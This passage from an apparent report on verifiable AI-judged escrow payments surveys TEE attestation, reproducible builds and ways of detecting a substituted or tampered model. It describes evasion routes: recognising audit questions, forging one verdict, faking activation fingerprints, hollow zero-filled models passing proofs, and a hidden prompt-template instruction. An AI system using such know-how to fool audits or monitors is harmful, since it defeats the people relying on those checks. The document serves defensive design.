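A dishonest operator might keep two logs and show one of them only to the victim. To prevent this, independent *witnesses* sign each new root after checking that it extends the last one they signed, and the verifier requires signatures from several of them. Browser makers already require public logs for website certificates. Levsen's list of future work for Debian includes logs that would let people compare rebuilders' results.

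A log doesn't stop anyone from publishing malware, and it helps only if somebody watches it. It would have added little at TanStack, where the attackers published their packages openly.

### Google's firmware: a signed binary without its source

Even if the escrow's developer makes the whole resolver reproducible, outsiders may still have to trust a cloud company for part of the measurement. On Google Cloud, that part covers the firmware, which Google publishes as a binary with signed measurements.

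Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Google builds the firmware with private tools from its own version of the open-source OVMF, and even the public version of OVMF doesn't build reproducibly. An auditor would have to work out what the firmware does from the binary, which is slow and easy to get wrong.

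Even if the source code were published, a customer could confirm that the firmware was harmless and still receive a malicious hardware table. Google's host also supplies these tables, and Google publishes no signed reference values for them. BadAML used such tables to run code inside an attested machine.

Microsoft has published the source code of the software that starts Azure's confidential virtual machines, but outsiders can't confirm that the binary on its servers was built from that source. With either Google or Microsoft, the auditor can check the resolver but has to trust the provider for the code that starts before it. Google also offers physical machines on which customers can install their own software. An escrow operator could use one to replace Google's firmware with a reproducible alternative, though Google would still control the building.

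### When the source code is the problem

A reproducible build of malicious or faulty source code is still malicious or faulty. If the resolver's source code treats an estimated arrival date as an actual one, all five rebuilders will reproduce the error, and their matching hashes may give the buyer unwarranted confidence.

Malicious source code can be hard to recognise. In 2003, somebody tried to add a backdoor to the Linux kernel in two lines that looked like an ordinary check. Wheeler recounts that they used a single equals sign, which changes a value, where a reader would expect the double sign that compares two values. Every rebuild of that source code would have matched, so comparing builds would not have revealed the backdoor. The developers caught it because their change-tracking tools reported a discrepancy and people then examined the lines.

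Publishing source code gives outsiders a chance to find backdoors. A developer at the software company Borland put a secret account with a fixed password into its InterBase database in about 1994, and the company sold the product for years without warning the public. Borland released the source code in July 2000, and outside programmers found the account less than six months later.

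## How can a substituted AI model be detected?

Reviewers sometimes find a backdoor by reading source code, but they can't read a model's weights in the same way. The weights are billions of numbers, and an attacker can change some of them without leaving anything a person would recognise. Outsiders can still check whether the evaluator ran the model that the buyer and supplier agreed on. Serving a different or altered model is called *model substitution*.

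A provider might substitute a cheaper model to save money, which is worthwhile only if it does so thousands of times. An intruder might need just one false verdict on a $1 million shipment, whatever the computing cost. Several detection methods that work well against the provider are almost useless against the intruder.

### What counts as the same model

The same weights can give different answers, so the escrow agreement has to fix more than the weights:

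| What to fix | What it is | How a change could affect the shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Another model may read the port's register differently |
| Tokenizer | The program that splits text into tokens | The model may misread a date |
| Prompt template | The standing text around each question | A hidden instruction may tell the model to accept estimated dates |
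| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights added later | The model behaves differently although the main weights file has the same hash |
| Numerical precision | How many digits the computer keeps for each number | Rounding the weights (*quantisation*) makes the model cheaper and slightly different |
| Sampling settings | How the model chooses among likely next tokens, including the random seed | Another seed may produce another verdict |
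| Software and hardware | The programs and chips that do the arithmetic | Rounding differences may tip a close case |
| Tools | Search engines and other programs the model can call | The model may see different evidence |

### A version name is only a promise

When a company hosts the model, the customer requests it by name and gets back text, usually labelled with the same name. The server's software writes that label and can write the same one whichever model produced the text, so even the timestamped version names in Andrew Hall's proposal need a separate check.

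Asking a model what it is doesn't help much in detecting a substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models identity questions 500 times each. The models often named their family and developer, but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. Models from other companies usually claimed to be Meta's LLaMA when given a hidden instruction to do so.

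Honest companies can also serve output that differs from what the named model should produce. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that hosted the Kimi K2 model. Some companies' versions matched the reference version only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

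*Relays* resell access to other companies' models, so they can also make the swap. A relay can profit by charging for an expensive model and forwarding the question to a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, cite measurements showing deceptive claims among relays "at a meaningful scale".

### Testing a hosted model from outside

Customers who can only send questions and read answers can test for a substituted model statistically, by comparing how often it gives particular answers with how often the genuine model does. Suppose the genuine model, asked to pick a number from 1 to 10, answers 7 in 80% of tries, while a cheaper model does so in 55%. After 50 tries, the two are fairly easy to tell apart.

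Miao and colleagues built an audit from five questions of this kind. The auditor sends 250 requests to the suspect service and compares the answers with stored answers from the model's official service. A statistical test combines the evidence from all five questions, with a threshold set so that it wrongly flags an honest service about 5% of the time. In trials with 16 models from 10 families, the audit detected most complete substitutions, for an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

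A quantised version of a model can be harder to detect than an unrelated model. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish a model's text from its quantised version's, and the programs did no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same method to distinguish unrelated models about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues also tried a test that compares whole sets of answers. On smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, even when the quantised version gave every answer.

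A provider can also use the cheap model for only some requests, or recognise the audit questions and send those to the genuine model. The altered servers at KelpDAO similarly responded selectively. An auditor can try to disguise the questions as ordinary traffic, but this is hard when the questions ask for favourite numbers and the ordinary requests contain shipping documents.

A failed audit doesn't prove fraud, because a changed system prompt or sampling setting can also cause a failure. The test is therefore stricter than its name suggests, which suits an escrow that has to fix those settings anyway. Customers have also started to audit other promises. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) covers whether a service applied the amount of reasoning it charged for.

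Statistical audits are a cheap way to catch a dishonest reseller, and anyone who uses a relay should run them. They can't protect the shipment from a targeted intruder, who can let the real model answer all 250 audit questions about numbers and colours and forge only the answer that releases the money.

### Hashing and signing the weights

If the evaluator runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), it can check the weights directly. The GPU's attestation doesn't cover the model, so the program on the main processor has to hash the weights before it sends them to the GPU. The program can then reject weights that don't match the agreed hash, or record the hash in a measurement register for the verifier to check. It should do the same for the tokenizer, prompt template and adapters, because an intruder could change one of those instead.

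The parties also need to know that the agreed hash belongs to the right model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification for *model signing*. The model's developer lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers them all. The signature identifies the publisher and exposes any later change to the files, but it doesn't show which model a server is running. The escrow agreement should therefore name the exact hash, because a server that accepted anything with the developer's signature could load an older or weaker model.

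A company can publish the hash of a secret model without revealing its weights. The buyer could then confirm that every shipment used the same model, but couldn't tell how good it was or whether it contained a backdoor. An independent tester could examine the model under a confidentiality agreement and publish the results alongside the hash.

### Swapping the model after the check

The program calculates the hash when it loads the model, and the model may then run for weeks. An intruder who gets into the virtual machine during that time could load an adapter or overwrite some weights, and the attestation would still match. The attackers at LayerZero tampered with a running program in a similar way.

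When decisions are rare and valuable, the simplest remedy is to start a new virtual machine for each shipment, load and hash the weights again, and then attest. An intruder would then have only a few minutes to get in, even though loading is slower in confidential mode.

A device can also keep checking its model while the model runs. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for phones and similar devices, whose makers want to stop resellers from installing other models. The maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer carries a hidden signature, or *watermark*. Every 50 to 500 tokens, the device copies a few randomly chosen layers into its TEE and checks them for the watermark. If the watermark is missing, the device resets.

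Suppose an attacker has altered one layer out of 32 and each round checks four. The probability that the attacker escapes detection is 28/32, or 87.5%, in one round and 0.875²⁰, or about 7%, over 20 rounds. An attacker who replaces the whole model fails the first round.

An intruder could still swap the model between two rounds, just long enough to produce one short verdict. AttestLLM therefore also blocks the model if the memory holding it changes, but it relies on the operating system to report which memory that is. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system is trustworthy. That may be reasonable for a phone that passes through a reseller, but in the escrow the intruder may control the host's operating system.

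### Why one question can get two answers

Anyone who has the weights can also run the same query again and compare the answers. But the answers often differ even when nobody has substituted the model, and even at a *temperature* of zero, the setting that makes a model always choose the most likely next token.

The disagreement starts with rounding. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model computes enormous numbers of such sums, so adding the numbers in a different order can shift the result slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that shift can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then differ.

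In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the problem to *batching*, in which a server processes several customers' requests together. The server's software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are, so the answer about the shipment can depend on how busy the server was. Engineers had often blamed GPUs, whose many cores may finish in an unpredictable order.

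The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight. With *batch-invariant* software, which does the arithmetic in the same order regardless of how many requests arrive, all 1,000 responses were identical.

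Fixing the order makes the software slower, because it can't always use the fastest method for the current load. Thinking Machines Lab's test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% with a different implementation and set a goal of less than 20%. That first version didn't support models that use only part of their weights for each token, or models spread over more than two GPUs.

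The slowdown can be much smaller. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) found that response time increased by about 1.8% in their company's system, which builds on software that already did many of its sums in a fixed order. Every result matched exactly in 10,000 tests on two servers with NVIDIA H100 chips, but none matched between an H100 and the older A100. An escrow operator who uses EigenAI's method therefore has to fix the type of GPU in the agreement, whereas Gensyn says its Delphi platform gives identical output on different hardware. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the EigenAI team switched on error correction.

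### Re-running a decision exactly

If a model's output can be repeated exactly, an auditor can check a verdict as simply as a reproducible build, by running the model again and comparing the hashes. EigenAI adds a financial penalty, backed by a deposit that the operator puts down first. For each question, the operator publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer, with a signed receipt that contains their hashes. The request fixes the software, GPU type, driver version, sampling settings and seed, and it can include a hash of the documents.

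Anyone can then challenge the answer within a set period. A committee of other operators decrypts the request inside TEEs, runs it again and votes on whether the output is identical. If fewer than two-thirds confirm the answer, the challenged operator loses its deposit and the committee's answer replaces the original. The design assumes that members with at least two-thirds of the committee's deposits are honest.

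In the escrow, the party that loses the verdict has a strong incentive to challenge it. But the executor has to wait until the challenge period ends before releasing the money, because taking the operator's deposit doesn't recover $1 million that has already been paid out.

The seed also needs protection if the temperature is above zero. Suppose the goods haven't arrived and the genuine model wrongly outputs "arrived" in 5% of runs. An operator who can choose the seed would have a 95% chance of finding one that gives the wrong answer within 60 tries. Every re-run with that seed would then reproduce the wrong answer. Setting the temperature to zero avoids this. Otherwise, the buyer and supplier should fix the seed in a way the operator can't influence.

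### Re-running when the results don't match exactly

Many providers won't slow down their software or use the same chips as the auditor. Karvonen and colleagues developed DiFR to check them anyway. The provider and the auditor agree on a random seed. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, the software adds random noise calculated from the seed, and the token with the highest total wins:

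total = score + temperature × noise.

The noise is the same for both parties, so only rounding should make their totals differ. The auditor feeds the provider's finished text into a trusted copy of the model, which can process all of it in one pass. At each position, the auditor subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. Suppose the provider wrote "arrived" and the auditor's copy gives it a total of 8.41, while the highest total is 8.42, for "delayed". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. If "arrived" gets only 3.10, the gap is 5.32, which is almost certainly too large to be rounding.

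In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. DiFR distinguished a heavily quantised model from the genuine one almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes. When the provider and auditor used different GPUs, the basic version of the test couldn't reliably detect a small temperature change in the largest model.

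Those results concern faults that affect all of a provider's output, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that one token rarely provides enough evidence. A forged verdict may be an exception, because if an intruder overwrote a clear "not arrived", the gap at that word would probably be huge. In a close case, the gap might be too small for the auditor to distinguish the forgery from rounding. The escrow could treat such near-ties as undecided and refer them to a person.

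### How many decisions to re-run

If an auditor re-runs a random share q of all decisions and always recognises a false one, the chance of catching a provider who falsifies n decisions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| False decisions | 5% re-run | 20% re-run | All re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 100% |
| 60 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

Re-running one decision in 20 is therefore a good defence against a provider who cheats routinely, but it has only a 5% chance of catching an intruder who falsifies just the $1 million shipment. The auditor would have to re-run 95% of all decisions to catch that intruder 95% of the time.

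A deposit changes the calculation only if it is large. Alves and colleagues point out that cheating loses money on average when

(1 − p) × gain < p × deposit,

where p is the chance of detection. With a gain of $1 million and p at 5%, the deposit has to exceed $19 million. At 95%, about $53,000 is enough. An intruder who has broken into the operator's server isn't risking their own deposit, so even $19 million wouldn't deter them.

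It makes more sense to choose which decisions to re-run by value. An escrow company could re-run every verdict worth more than $10,000 and a random 5% of the rest. The auditor should pick the random sample only after the provider has committed to its answers, because a provider who knew the sample in advance could cheat on the others. Large payments should wait for the result of the re-run. Running a model twice costs very little compared with $1 million, and DiFR's single pass processes text several times faster than the original run generated it.

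### Committing to what happened inside the model

As a model processes each token, it produces *activations*, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. A different model produces different activations even when it writes the same words. In a second version of DiFR, the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the activations along with the text, and the auditor compares it with a fingerprint from a trusted copy of the model. This method identified a heavily quantised model from two tokens.

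Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the fingerprint doesn't show how the provider chose the words. An intruder could write "the goods have arrived", run that sentence through the genuine model and send the resulting activations, which would match perfectly. Fingerprints are therefore a more sensitive test than the text alone for detecting a cheaper substitute model, but they don't prevent an intruder from forging the verdict.

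If the auditor requests evidence only after the answer has gone out, a provider can serve customers with a cheap model and run the genuine one just for the auditor. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) closes this gap by making the provider commit to its evidence first. For every token, the provider records the 32 strongest features in one layer's activations. It combines the records into a hash tree, like the one in a public log of software releases, and sends the root with the answer. The auditor then picks random positions, and the provider has to reveal records that match the root.

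Liu tested this method on three models with up to 9 billion weights. The method rejected all 17 substitutes, including some that Liu had trained to imitate the genuine model's activations. Preparing the records added at most 2.1% to the computing time when the server handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% when it handled one.

A provider can still pass by running both models, sending the customer the cheap model's answer and committing to the genuine model's activations. Liu accepts this because a provider who pays to run the genuine model anyway has no reason to cheat. That reasoning holds for a provider who wants to save money, but not for an intruder who stands to gain $1 million and would be willing to pay for both models.

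### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights. With each answer, it can supply a proof that weights with this hash, applied to this question, produce this answer. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, repeating the calculation or trusting a chip manufacturer. If the signer requires a proof for every answer, an intruder can't forge even a single answer.

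Generating the proofs takes a long time. The first four rows below come from *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), and the last two from Karvonen and colleagues. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has 124 million weights.

| System | Model | Time to generate a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | GPT-2 scale | 15.8 seconds on a GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 scale | 21.8 seconds |
| NanoZK | Smallest GPT-2 | About 14 minutes, or 2 with 12 GPUs (both projected) |
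| ZKML | GPT-2 scale | 67 minutes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes per pass through the model |
| A 2025 compiler | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | About 44 minutes per token |

An escrow could wait 13 minutes for a proof of a one-word verdict. If each token required its own proof, proving the output of a model that reasons for 2,000 tokens before answering would take about 18 days. That estimate may be too high, because a prover could in principle check the finished text in one pass, as DiFR does. Even so, the models in the table are much smaller and weaker than those an escrow would want to use in late 2026.

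NanoZK proves each layer separately, so an auditor can save time by checking only some of them. Wang cautions that this would miss tampering confined to the unchecked layers. For a valuable decision, the auditor should check every layer.

### Hollow-LLM: a valid proof for an empty model

In July 2026, Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, described how a provider can obtain valid proofs for a large model while doing only a small model's work. They exploit the fact that each layer adds something to its input:

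output = input + change.

A layer that adds a change to its input will pass the input on unaltered if all the weights that determine the change are zero. A provider could therefore advertise an 80-layer model that has an ordinary 20-layer model in its first 20 layers and zeros in the other 60. The provider publishes the hash of the whole model but runs only the first 20 layers to answer customers. If an auditor requests a proof, the provider calculates one for all 80 layers, and the proof is valid because the 80-layer model produces the same answer. In a second version, the provider makes the model look wider by storing several copies of the same numbers side by side.

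The cryptography correctly proves that some weights with the published hash produce a given answer, but it doesn't prove that those weights do anything useful. Gong and colleagues found guides in which cryptocurrency companies say such proofs confirm a model's size, so customers could easily misunderstand what they are buying.

Substituting a hollow model, meaning one full of zeros, works only if the weights are secret. If the escrow agreement names the hash of a public model, a hollow model will have a different hash and its proofs will fail. With a secret model, the hash in a proof can belong to a hollow model, and so can the hash that a trusted execution environment (TEE) reports. An independent test of the model's accuracy is a better safeguard than a claim about its size.

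Hollow-LLM mainly lets a provider overcharge. The provider has to choose the weights before publishing the hash, so it can't use the attack to change a particular verdict later. But a buyer whose agreement specifies a large model may still get the less reliable judgement of a small one.

### Which method catches which attacker?

| Method | What it requires | Main cost | A provider who routinely uses a cheaper model | An intruder who falsifies one verdict |
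|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical audit | Access to the service and to a trusted reference | A few cents | Often caught, unless the provider recognises the audit | Not caught |
| Hash of the weights in a TEE | Protected processor and GPU, and an agreed hash | Usually a few per cent in speed, plus loading time | Caught | Blocked, unless the intruder defeats the TEE or the program |
| Watermark checks on a device | A TEE and a trustworthy operating system | Regular pauses for checks | Caught | Not reliably caught if the intruder controls the operating system |
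| Exact re-run | The weights, the same type of GPU and deterministic software | A second run, and 2–60% slower service | Caught by a small sample | Caught if the auditor re-runs that verdict |
| DiFR | The weights and a shared seed | One fast pass | Caught after hundreds or thousands of tokens | Probably caught in clear cases, if the auditor checks that verdict |
| Committed activations | The provider's cooperation and reference data for the model | About 2% on a busy server | Caught, or made to pay for the genuine model | Not caught if the intruder runs both models |
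| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof with every verdict and an agreed hash | Minutes to days | Caught, but can overstate the size of a secret model | Blocked |

For the $1 million shipment, the best choice is probably to use a public model at temperature zero and repeat the run exactly before payment. The buyer and supplier can each hire someone to do this on their own hardware, so the check doesn't depend on the TEE that ran the original. The check can't reveal the correct model's own errors, because the re-run will repeat them.

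Many of the most capable models are not public, so outsiders can't re-run them. Their owners could run them in TEEs and publish the hashes, or supply proofs once those become fast enough. Until they do, an escrow that uses such a model has to trust the company about which model answered. A statistical audit can test whether the company generally serves the model it claims to, but not which model gave a particular answer. The parties may have to choose between a more capable model and one whose identity they can check.

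## How do the checks fit together in one decision?

Suppose the buyer and supplier choose a public model for the $1 million escrow, so that both can re-run it. The checks protect the payment only if they all apply to the same decision. Otherwise an intruder could pair a genuine attestation from last week with a genuine judgement about someone else's shipment. The pipeline therefore produces a *decision record*, a signed file that ties the decision to its question, evidence, prompt, model and program.

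### The record, field by field

In this version of the escrow, the executor is a smart contract, and an independent auditor runs the verifier, which checks attestations.

| Field | Contents | Who produces it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question identifier | Escrow number 4172 | The contract | Signer and executor |
| Rules | Hash of the agreed sources, deadline, payee and sum | Buyer and supplier | Signer and executor |
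| Evidence hashes | One hash for each of the three documents | Resolver | Signer, buyer and supplier |
| Prompt hash | Hash of every instruction the model receives | Evaluator's program | Signer and executor |
| Model hash | Hash of the weights, tokenizer, adapters and settings | Evaluator's program | Signer and executor |
| Program measurements | Hashes of the resolver's and evaluator's software | Their processors | Verifier |
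| Nonce | A random number for this decision only | Verifier | Verifier |
| Output | "Arrived 30 May", and the decision to pay | Evaluator and resolver | Auditors who re-run the model |
| Time | When the resolver finished the record | Resolver, from a signed time source | Signer and executor |

A hash identifies a document but doesn't preserve it, so the resolver also gives the buyer and supplier copies of all three documents. They can open the port's register in their own browsers and compare it with the copy that the model read. At KelpDAO, the altered nodes returned false data to only one reader, so comparing it with what other readers received would have exposed them. Any comparison should use the arrival entry rather than the page's hash, because a web page can change slightly each time it loads.

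The evidence hashes can't show that the documents are true. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a weather website. A system can establish that a report of rain came from that site, but not that it is raining.

### From agreement to payment

1. The buyer and supplier agree on the rules, prompt and model. The contract stores the three hashes and assigns the question its number.
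2. When the decision is due, the resolver requests a nonce from the verifier.
3. The resolver fetches and hashes the documents, then sends them to the evaluator with the prompt and nonce.
4. The evaluator's program hashes the model and prompt, runs the model and signs the answer together with all the hashes.
5. The resolver applies the rules, completes the record and signs it. It attaches an attestation report from each machine, containing the nonce and a hash of that machine's signing key.
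6. The verifier checks both reports against the reference values and signs the result.
7. The signer compares the other fields and fetches the port's register itself. Auditors for the buyer and supplier re-run the model. If everything agrees, the signer signs a hash of the record.
8. The contract checks the signatures of the resolver, verifier and signer. It compares the rules, prompt and model hashes with its stored copies, and confirms that question 4172 is still open and the record is less than a day old. It then marks the question as settled and pays.

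Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase started, uses a similar record in a system without AI. Base's *TEE Prover* describes a program in an AWS Nitro Enclave that recalculates a batch of transactions and signs the result only if it matches the claimed one. The signed message includes the starting and final states, a hash of the settings and a hash of the program's measurement. It also names the account that will submit the message, so no other account can use the signature.

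Base uses a separate service that has the enclave's attestation verified once and adds the enclave's key to a public registry. Base's contract then checks each signature against the registry instead of examining an attestation each time. This saves work when a system signs many messages. The escrow makes only one decision per shipment, so it can use a new attestation each time.

### When a field is missing

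The signer and executor must refuse a record with a missing field, because an intruder who can't forge a value may leave it out. 0G's *Verifiable Execution* shows how software could get this wrong. 0G runs a network of AI providers whose machines sign their answers inside TEEs. Customers reach the providers through a router, which can check the signature and report "true" or "false". If the customer didn't request a check, the result is empty. A signer that rejected only "false" would accept every unchecked answer, so the signer should accept only "true".

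Even "true" means only that the router reported a successful check. 0G acknowledges this and explains that customers can check for themselves by looking up the provider's signing address on a blockchain, fetching the signature, verifying it and comparing the signed text with the answer they received.

Where the refusal happens also matters. On Base, the server's operator can choose whether the server checks the registry before processing a request, but can't stop the contract from checking it. The escrow's contract should likewise enforce as many of the comparisons as it can.

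### Attacking one component at a time

Each row of the table assumes that the intruder has compromised only the component named and that the other parties do their checks.

| Attack | Which check fails | Who notices | When | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped resolver program | Its measurement doesn't match the reference value | Verifier | Before payment | The processor reports accurately, and nobody has approved the altered program |
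| Swapped model | The model hash doesn't match the agreement | Signer and executor | Before payment | An approved evaluator program hashed the weights it ran |
| Changed prompt | The prompt hash doesn't match the agreement | Signer and executor | Before payment | The hash covers every instruction |
| Stolen signer credentials | The resolver's and verifier's signatures are missing | Executor | Before payment | Their keys are on other machines with other administrators |
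| Replayed old record | The nonce is old, the question is closed or the record has expired | Verifier or executor | Before payment | The verifier remembers its nonces, and the executor remembers settled questions |
| Forged attestation | No attestation check fails, but a re-run gives a different verdict | The buyer's or supplier's auditor | Before payment, if the signer waits for the re-run | The auditors have the model and accurate evidence |

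The verifier should confirm the evaluator program's measurement before comparing the model and prompt hashes to detect a swap. An altered program could run any model and still write the agreed hash in the record.

If the contract accepted the signer's signature alone, as Resolv's did, no check would stop a thief with the signer's credentials. The owner might learn of the theft from the signing log after the money was gone.

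Meta initially overlooked replay in its private AI service for WhatsApp. A pre-launch review listed in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One of the eight was that attestation did not guarantee freshness, so a client might have accepted an old report. Meta addressed all the problems before release, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026).

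A forged attestation is the hardest of the six to detect, because the forger can copy every approved value into it. Forgery is even easier if the verifier doesn't check the measurements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how the *TEE.fail* researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel's check validates the signature and patch level, but the verifier has to compare the measurements itself.

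If the forger changes the verdict but not the evidence, the auditors' re-run will expose the change. If the forger also alters the port's register, the re-run may reproduce the false verdict, but the signer's own copy of the register won't match. If the model is secret, outsiders can't re-run it, so the escrow has to rely more on machines with chips from different manufacturers.

### Who compares the values

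If the pipeline's operator also runs the verifier and signer and controls the contract, none of these checks restrains the operator, yet the buyer will receive a complete record with valid signatures. The record won't have prevented the payment, but it might help the buyer in court, since anyone can compare its prompt hash with the agreement.

At least one party that doesn't answer to the operator must therefore compare the values before payment and be able to block the payment. Intel's *What's New* describes an independent verification service that checks some Google Cloud machines, so the company that verifies the attestation is not the one that runs the server. For Intel processors, however, Intel then both makes the chip and verifies its report. The escrow could have its auditor repeat the check with different software.

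### Who may approve a new version?

Every update to the resolver needs a new reference value, and one person may be able to approve that value alone. Phala, a company that rents out TEE servers, lets customers record their approved versions in a smart contract. According to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, the account that first deployed a program can initially add or remove approved code by itself.

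For production systems, Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven approvers from at least two organisations, a threshold of at least two-thirds and a delay of 24 to 72 hours before a change takes effect. The escrow could have six approvers, two each from the buyer, the supplier and the auditor, and require four approvals. No party could then approve a version alone or block one alone, since blocking takes three approvers. The developer would propose updates but have no vote.

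The approvers should wait until independent rebuilders have matched the new measurement to published source code, then record their decision in a public log. *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a post on the Flashbots forum, explains why approval by several people isn't enough. A program's owner could install a version that copies out secret data, then install a clean version to remove the evidence. If neither update was public, users might never find out.

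A slow procedure also delays urgent repairs. Phala applies the same delay to removing a version as to adding one, even in an emergency, so that nobody can make a covert change. A resolver with a known flaw could therefore keep receiving its secret keys for up to three days after the approvers voted to remove it.

Adding a version gives a program new power, while removing one takes power away, so the two don't need the same delay. A pipeline can approve new versions slowly and still react quickly if any single approver can pause payments. An emergency might go like this:

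- *Monday, 09:00.* A researcher reports that a malicious web page can take over the resolver. Ten minutes later, one approver pauses all payments.
- *Monday, 15:00.* The developer publishes a repaired version, and rebuilders start checking it.
- *Tuesday, 09:00.* Four approvers accept the new version, and a 48-hour delay begins.
- *Thursday, 09:00.* The contract adds the new measurement, deletes the old one and resumes payments.

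The supplier waits three days, but nobody can use the known flaw to take the $1 million in the meantime. The resolver should judge all pending shipments again, because an intruder may have exploited the flaw before Monday. The operator should also replace any secrets the old version held.

The power to pause payments needs limits. Any countdown to refunding the buyer must stop during a pause, or the buyer's approvers could pause payments until the refund fell due. A pause by one person could expire after 24 hours unless approvers from two parties extended it.

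Routine updates don't require a pause. Base runs the old and new programs side by side and registers keys for both. When the registry switches to the new measurement, the contract stops accepting the old program's signatures.

### Mixing chips, clouds and operators

One broken TEE should not be able to release the money. The escrow could run three evaluators, each with a different operator, for example on an Intel server at Google, an AMD server at Microsoft and a Nitro Enclave at Amazon. The contract would pay automatically only if all three gave the same verdict. Otherwise it would hold the money and refer the decision to a person, so an intruder with one forged attestation could delay the payment but not cause it.

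In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) suggest running the same work on TEEs from several manufacturers so that each party can later choose which attestation to trust. Each extra machine is another place where secrets could leak, so every evaluator needs its own signing key to prevent an attacker who breaks into one machine from signing for the others.

Three clouds can still share a weakness. If the Intel and AMD servers both use NVIDIA GPUs, they depend on the same GPU manufacturer. A third evaluator could avoid GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype did this on Nitro, running a small, compressed Llama model at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes, plus the time to read the documents, and cost about three cents. That is acceptable for a large payment, but a model that small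 may misread the port's register.

Rounding may also make the three machines word their answers differently, so the contract should compare their verdicts and leave exact comparisons to auditors with matching hardware. Software can be another shared weakness. *Dstack* (2025) describes a system that lets a program move between different manufacturers' TEEs, which makes it easier to use diverse hardware. But if all three evaluators use that system, a flaw in it could affect them all.

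Different companies may also be subject to the same government. The United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. They threaten secrets more directly than verdicts, but they are another reason to spread the evaluators over several countries.

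Base combines two kinds of proof, one from a TEE and one zero-knowledge. Withdrawals take one day if both support the same result, according to Base's *Proof System*. If only one does, they take five days, down from seven originally. If the two conflict, the zero-knowledge proof overrides the TEE's result. The conflict also triggers an alert that disables the prover concerned, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*.

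The longer wait helps only if somebody is watching and the second method works. Immunefi's *Hardcoded 10-block ZK witness interval makes 30-block challenge proofs unverifiable* reports a fault that would have made the second method fail. For the same transactions, Base's official challenge software produced a proof covering three intermediate results, while the contract expected one. The contract would have rejected an honest challenge, so a false TEE result could have survived. An escrow operator can look for such faults by submitting a false record to a test copy of the contract and checking that a challenge stops it.

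### How existing designs compare

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone itself checks that a server's measurements match software in a public log before encrypting a request for that server, and it sends no data if the check fails. Apple also hides who sent each request, so an intruder who has compromised one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. This would help against an intruder who cares about only one shipment, although shipping documents usually name the parties.

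Apple may publish the software up to 90 days after adding its hash to the log. During that time, outsiders can see that a new version exists but may not be able to inspect it. That delay is too long for an escrow, where the money could be gone within minutes.

Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident ledger of the hardware there and says components that could leak user data must have attestations rooted in at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host's software for outsiders to inspect. These checks go further than those of most TEE services, but Apple alone still decides which software its phones will trust. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud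 for the First Time* (2026) quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what would happen if a government made demands of Google that Apple would have fought.

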